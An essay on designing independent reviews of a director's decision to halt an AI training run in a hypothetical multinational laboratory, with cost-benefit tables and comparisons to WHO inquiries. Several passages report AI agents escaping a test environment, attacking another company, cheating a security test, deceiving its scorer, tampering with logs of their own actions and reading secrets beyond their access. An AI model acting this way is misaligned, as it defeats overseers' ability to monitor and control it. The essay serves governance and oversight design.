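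The evaluator would choose the reviewers from a list of people who already had security clearance, since vetting them after the event could take months. Five would be enough for this case: two engineers who have managed large training runs, an investigator of computer break-ins, someone who has run a hazardous plant in another industry, and a judge as chair. The evaluator would exclude anyone who had advised the director on the halt, worked for the laboratory or its contractors, or was nominated by the two suspended members. The influenza committee's trouble over its members' double roles is a good reason to publish the reviewers' interests before they start work.

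Outside reviewers can also depend on the organization they are judging without taking its money. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models and companies, has a conflict-of-interest policy and is funded by donations, according to its website. AI companies also give it access to their models and let it use them for free. The access matters more than the free use, because a company that dislikes METR's findings can decline to invite it again. Reviewers with a treaty right of entry would not depend on being invited back.

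### Securing the evidence

An order to preserve records should take effect at the moment of the halt, before the evaluator names the reviewers. It should cover the alerts, access logs, staff messages, notes of phone calls and any estimate of the danger written down before the outcome was known. At the UN, an official's assistant kept shredding files for months after the Oil-for-Food inquiry began.

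In a laboratory, the model under investigation may also be able to alter the evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had found a way to cheat on a security test and tried to deceive the software that scored it. Their efforts included "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions". *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for one of its monitoring tools. Logs should therefore go straight to storage that neither the director nor a model can change.

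The laboratory should also keep a sealed copy of the model. The Decoder lists what METR thinks an independent investigation needs, including complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data, and the ability to run the models and reproduce what they did. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model behind the September escape and would start a fresh run instead. That may well have been safer, but a laboratory that also deleted the old model would deprive reviewers of much of this evidence.

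Reviewers need access to secrets, and readers of their report need some way to judge findings that rest on them. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how much access and disclosure a voluntary arrangement can allow. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks in 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that confidential details could help other AI developers move faster.

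METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Unlike readers of the Ebola panel's report, METR's readers therefore know which conclusions they have to take on trust, but they still cannot check them.

METR's access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data allowed it to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

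Reviews can be published without such heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the danger of AI agents getting out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the speed of a company's research is probably a more valuable trade secret than most of what that report covered.

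A joint laboratory should allow redactions only in the public version, and the evaluator should choose them, because a director could otherwise classify her own mistakes. Cleared representatives of all nine members, including the two she suspended, would read the full text. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests something similar for Anthropic, that the US Congress subpoena the company to see the full report.

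### Judging the halt

The terms of reference should require reviewers to assess separately whether the director had the authority to act, whether she acted in time, and whether her decisions were reasonable. The review should cover everything from the first warning to the restart. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI itself set the period to be examined, 7 to 13 July. This left out 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff had looked into a warning and decided not to stop the test. METR (2026) adds that the scope also excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies, and that the three investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises.

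OpenAI disclosed the June decision in its own report. But the outside investigators had not seen that report before publication, according to Redwood Research, and confirming its claims was not part of their task.

The director in the invented case had the authority to halt the run if the treaty allows it. The director's authority to suspend two members is more doubtful. Forethought's draft, for example, requires a two-thirds vote for major decisions, which include enforcing the organization's agreements. Under that text, a director could defend a brief suspension as a security measure, but the longer it lasted, the more it would look like a penalty that only the governing body could impose.

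The director halted the run within an hour but waited until day 3 to tell the governing body. Telling it sooner would have had almost no downside. She might answer that the intruder could have been working for one of the two members, and that a general notice would have alerted them. That is a fair reason not to tell everyone, but she could have told the chair in confidence on day 1.

To judge reasonableness, the reviewers should apply the test from the influenza case, *pL* > *C*, separately to each measure the director took. All the figures below are invented. A disaster would cost $20 billion, each day of the halt costs $15 million, and each day of the suspensions costs the two members $5 million.

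| Decision | Expected loss prevented (*pL*) | Cost (*C*) | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt the run until engineers close the gap, 5 days** | 2% × $20 billion = $400 million | $75 million | Yes |
| **Keep it halted for further tests, 7 days** | 0.2% × $20 billion = $40 million | $105 million | No |
| **Suspend the two members until they have new login details, 2 days** | 0.1% × $20 billion = $20 million | $10 million | Yes |
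| **Continue the suspensions, 10 days** | 0.01% × $20 billion = $2 million | $50 million | No |

A single verdict on the twelve days would hide these differences. The whole halt passes the test because it cost $180 million and, on day 1, could be expected to save $400 million. But nearly all the benefit came from the first five days.

The reviewers should also repeat the calculation with the estimates that informed people held at the time. Suppose the laboratory's engineers put the danger on day 1 anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent. Even at 0.5 percent, the expected saving is $100 million, so the five-day halt was justified on every estimate. Suppose that on day 5 they put the remaining danger between 0.05 and 0.6 percent. The extra week would then save between $10 million and $120 million, and only the most worried engineers could defend spending $105 million on it. The reviewers could fairly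 call that week a mistake, but one that a careful person could have made.

The loss from a halt also depends on what other developers are doing. If rivals outside the laboratory continue training, its members may lose part of their lead in twelve days, which could matter far more than the idle computers. Forethought wants its project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, partly so that it can slow down without being overtaken. A monopoly lowers *C*, so a director has less excuse for continuing.

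### From draft findings to a recorded vote

The director should see the draft findings and the evidence for them, and have two weeks to reply. Annan had only eight days to answer the Oil-for-Food committee. Her reply could change the result. For example, she might produce a note from day 5 in which her security staff warned of a second gap, which would make the extra week of tests look much better.

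The evaluator should publish a summary that dates each important decision, identifies who made it, and answers each question in the terms of reference. OpenAI's outside review of its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no such rule. The board dismissed him in November 2023, he returned within days, and the law firm WilmerHale then examined the episode.

OpenAI published only a summary. A March 2024 article, copied on the techyes page *Openai sam altman investigation board results*, called it "frustratingly light on details". WilmerHale concluded that the old board had expected the dismissal to "mitigate internal management challenges" and had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. Readers could therefore learn some of what had not led to the dismissal, but not what Altman had done to lose the board's trust. He rejoined the board, and outsiders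 could not judge whether the evidence supported that outcome.

Twelve weeks, about as long as METR spent at Anthropic, would be a reasonable deadline for the final report. Reviewers could deliver a bare chronology after three weeks, because the same director is still in charge of the same model and the governing body may need to limit her powers before the final report is ready.

The governing body should then have to vote within a month and publish how each member voted and why. It could endorse the director's decisions, reprimand her, narrow her powers or dismiss her. On these facts, it might endorse the five-day halt, reprimand her for the late notice, and require its own approval for any suspension longer than two days. The two suspended members should be able to speak but not vote, since they are parties to the dispute. A majority owner could still protect a director it likes, but it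 would have to do so publicly.

### If the director had not halted the run

Suppose instead that the director receives the same alert on day 1 and lets the run continue. By the middle estimate, she has passed up an expected saving of $400 million to avoid a five-day halt that would have cost $75 million. That was a bad decision even if nothing goes wrong, which is 98% likely. In that case few members will ask for an inquiry, so the triggers must include alerts that nobody acted on.

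The reviewers should also compare her choice with milder measures, such as a short halt, which she could have ordered even if she had doubts about a long one. Stopping the run for one day to inspect it would have cost $15 million. Even with only a 5 percent chance of exposing the danger in time, the inspection would have saved an expected $20 million.

For example, OpenAI staff decided on 27 June 2026 that a test did not need to stop. Axios reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity, which staff had traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The attack on Hugging Face peaked two weeks later, and OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. The company later wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

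The company's wording overstates the role of hindsight here. A month before the June warning, another OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and had found agents reaching the internet without permission, so the company already had enough information to take the warning seriously. A reviewer would have to find out whether the on-call staff knew about the earlier sightings. If they did, they misjudged the danger; otherwise, the fault lay with whoever was supposed to pass such reports on.

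The September escape raises a different question about responsibility because it unfolded in minutes. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until it was stopped manually. OpenAI has since installed a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

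At that speed, the head of a laboratory will often hear about an emergency after others have dealt with it. The reviewers would then be judging her supervision more than her own decision. They should ask whether she had made sure someone tested the automatic shutdown, whether the staff on duty had authority to stop a run without asking, and whether those staff expected trouble for stopping one unnecessarily.

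### Where the comparison with WHO breaks down

The most obvious difference from WHO is secrecy. WHO had some confidential contracts and emails, but an epidemic takes place in public, and doctors, journalists and aid groups could contradict WHO about Ebola. Few people outside a closed laboratory would know that an alert had sounded. AP could reconstruct Chan's decisions from leaked emails, but a leak from an AI laboratory might reveal how to build or steal the model. Fewer people would therefore risk leaking, and governments would punish it more severely.

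Experts without conflicts of interest would also be scarce. Every country has public-health officials, but few people have conducted the largest AI training runs, and most of them work for a handful of companies. A successful joint laboratory would worsen the shortage. Under Forethought's draft, members could not train large models elsewhere without the project's approval, so most people with recent experience would work for the laboratory or its contractors. Reviewers from aviation or nuclear power could judge the chain of command and how alerts were handled, but they would need help to judge whether the model was dangerous.

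The director would also control most of the evidence, because nearly all of it is on the laboratory's computers. WHO's reviewers could not compel governments to talk, but much of what they needed was in hospitals and health ministries that the Director-General did not run.

This concentration also has an advantage. OpenAI could date the September alert to the minute, whereas the Ebola panel never said when any warning reached Chan. Reviewers can also rerun a preserved model under similar conditions and count its escape attempts, which nobody can do with an epidemic. Such tests would help show whether the director's estimate of the danger was good, though not what she knew on day 1.

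The last and most serious difference is that WHO's reviews rest on the assumption that there will be another epidemic in which to do better. If someone steals a powerful model, the laboratory cannot recall the copies. Those who favour a joint laboratory also fear worse accidents, in which people lose control of an AI system. A review would come too late for the people harmed by such a disaster, and there might be no laboratory left to reform.

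Members would therefore need stronger checks before and during a run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company says it has not yet reached its goal of full "safety cases" like those in aviation and nuclear power. In a joint laboratory, the evaluator could read such documents before the run and watch the alerts during it. The documents would also give later reviewers a dated record of what the director believed about the risk.

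### Whether a review would make a director timid

A director who knows reviewers will scrutinize every halt may hesitate to order one. The worry is reasonable. The Ebola panel thought criticism over influenza had helped delay the alarm in 2014, although it published little evidence for this.

In the invented case, a five-day halt costs $75 million and could prevent a $20 billion loss, so it is worth ordering whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.375 percent. Under the earlier formula for blame, a director who cared only about her reputation would order the halt at that threshold only if people blamed her about 266 times as heavily for a missed disaster as for a false alarm. No governing body could arrange that, so it would have to reduce the blame for false alarms.

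The treaty could protect careful decisions by barring the governing body from penalizing a director for halting a run if she wrote down her estimates at the time, those estimates fell within the range of what informed colleagues believed, and she gave notice within a day. The protection should not cover every halt, because a director who faced no blame for false alarms might stop a run on the slightest doubt or use a safety alert to punish a member she disliked.

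Without a review, the two suspended members would still accuse the director, and nobody would be in a position to clear her. The automatic trigger also helps her, because a review that follows every long halt does not imply that she did anything wrong, whereas one that needs a vote would start only if a majority already suspected her. The same rule covers ignored alerts, so she could not avoid a review by doing nothing.

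OpenAI's conduct in 2026 offers a little evidence that an organization can be cautious while under scrutiny. After the Hugging Face attack, the company faced a Senate investigation and a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, and other states asked it to preserve its documents. It announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August and a broader pause in September. But an embarrassed company has its own reasons to look careful, and the outside pressure came mostly from its failure to stop its agents, so the case is weaker evidence about a director whom critics accuse of stopping too soon. Her protection would have to be in the treaty before the first alert, since members who have just lost access to a model are unlikely to grant that protection afterwards.
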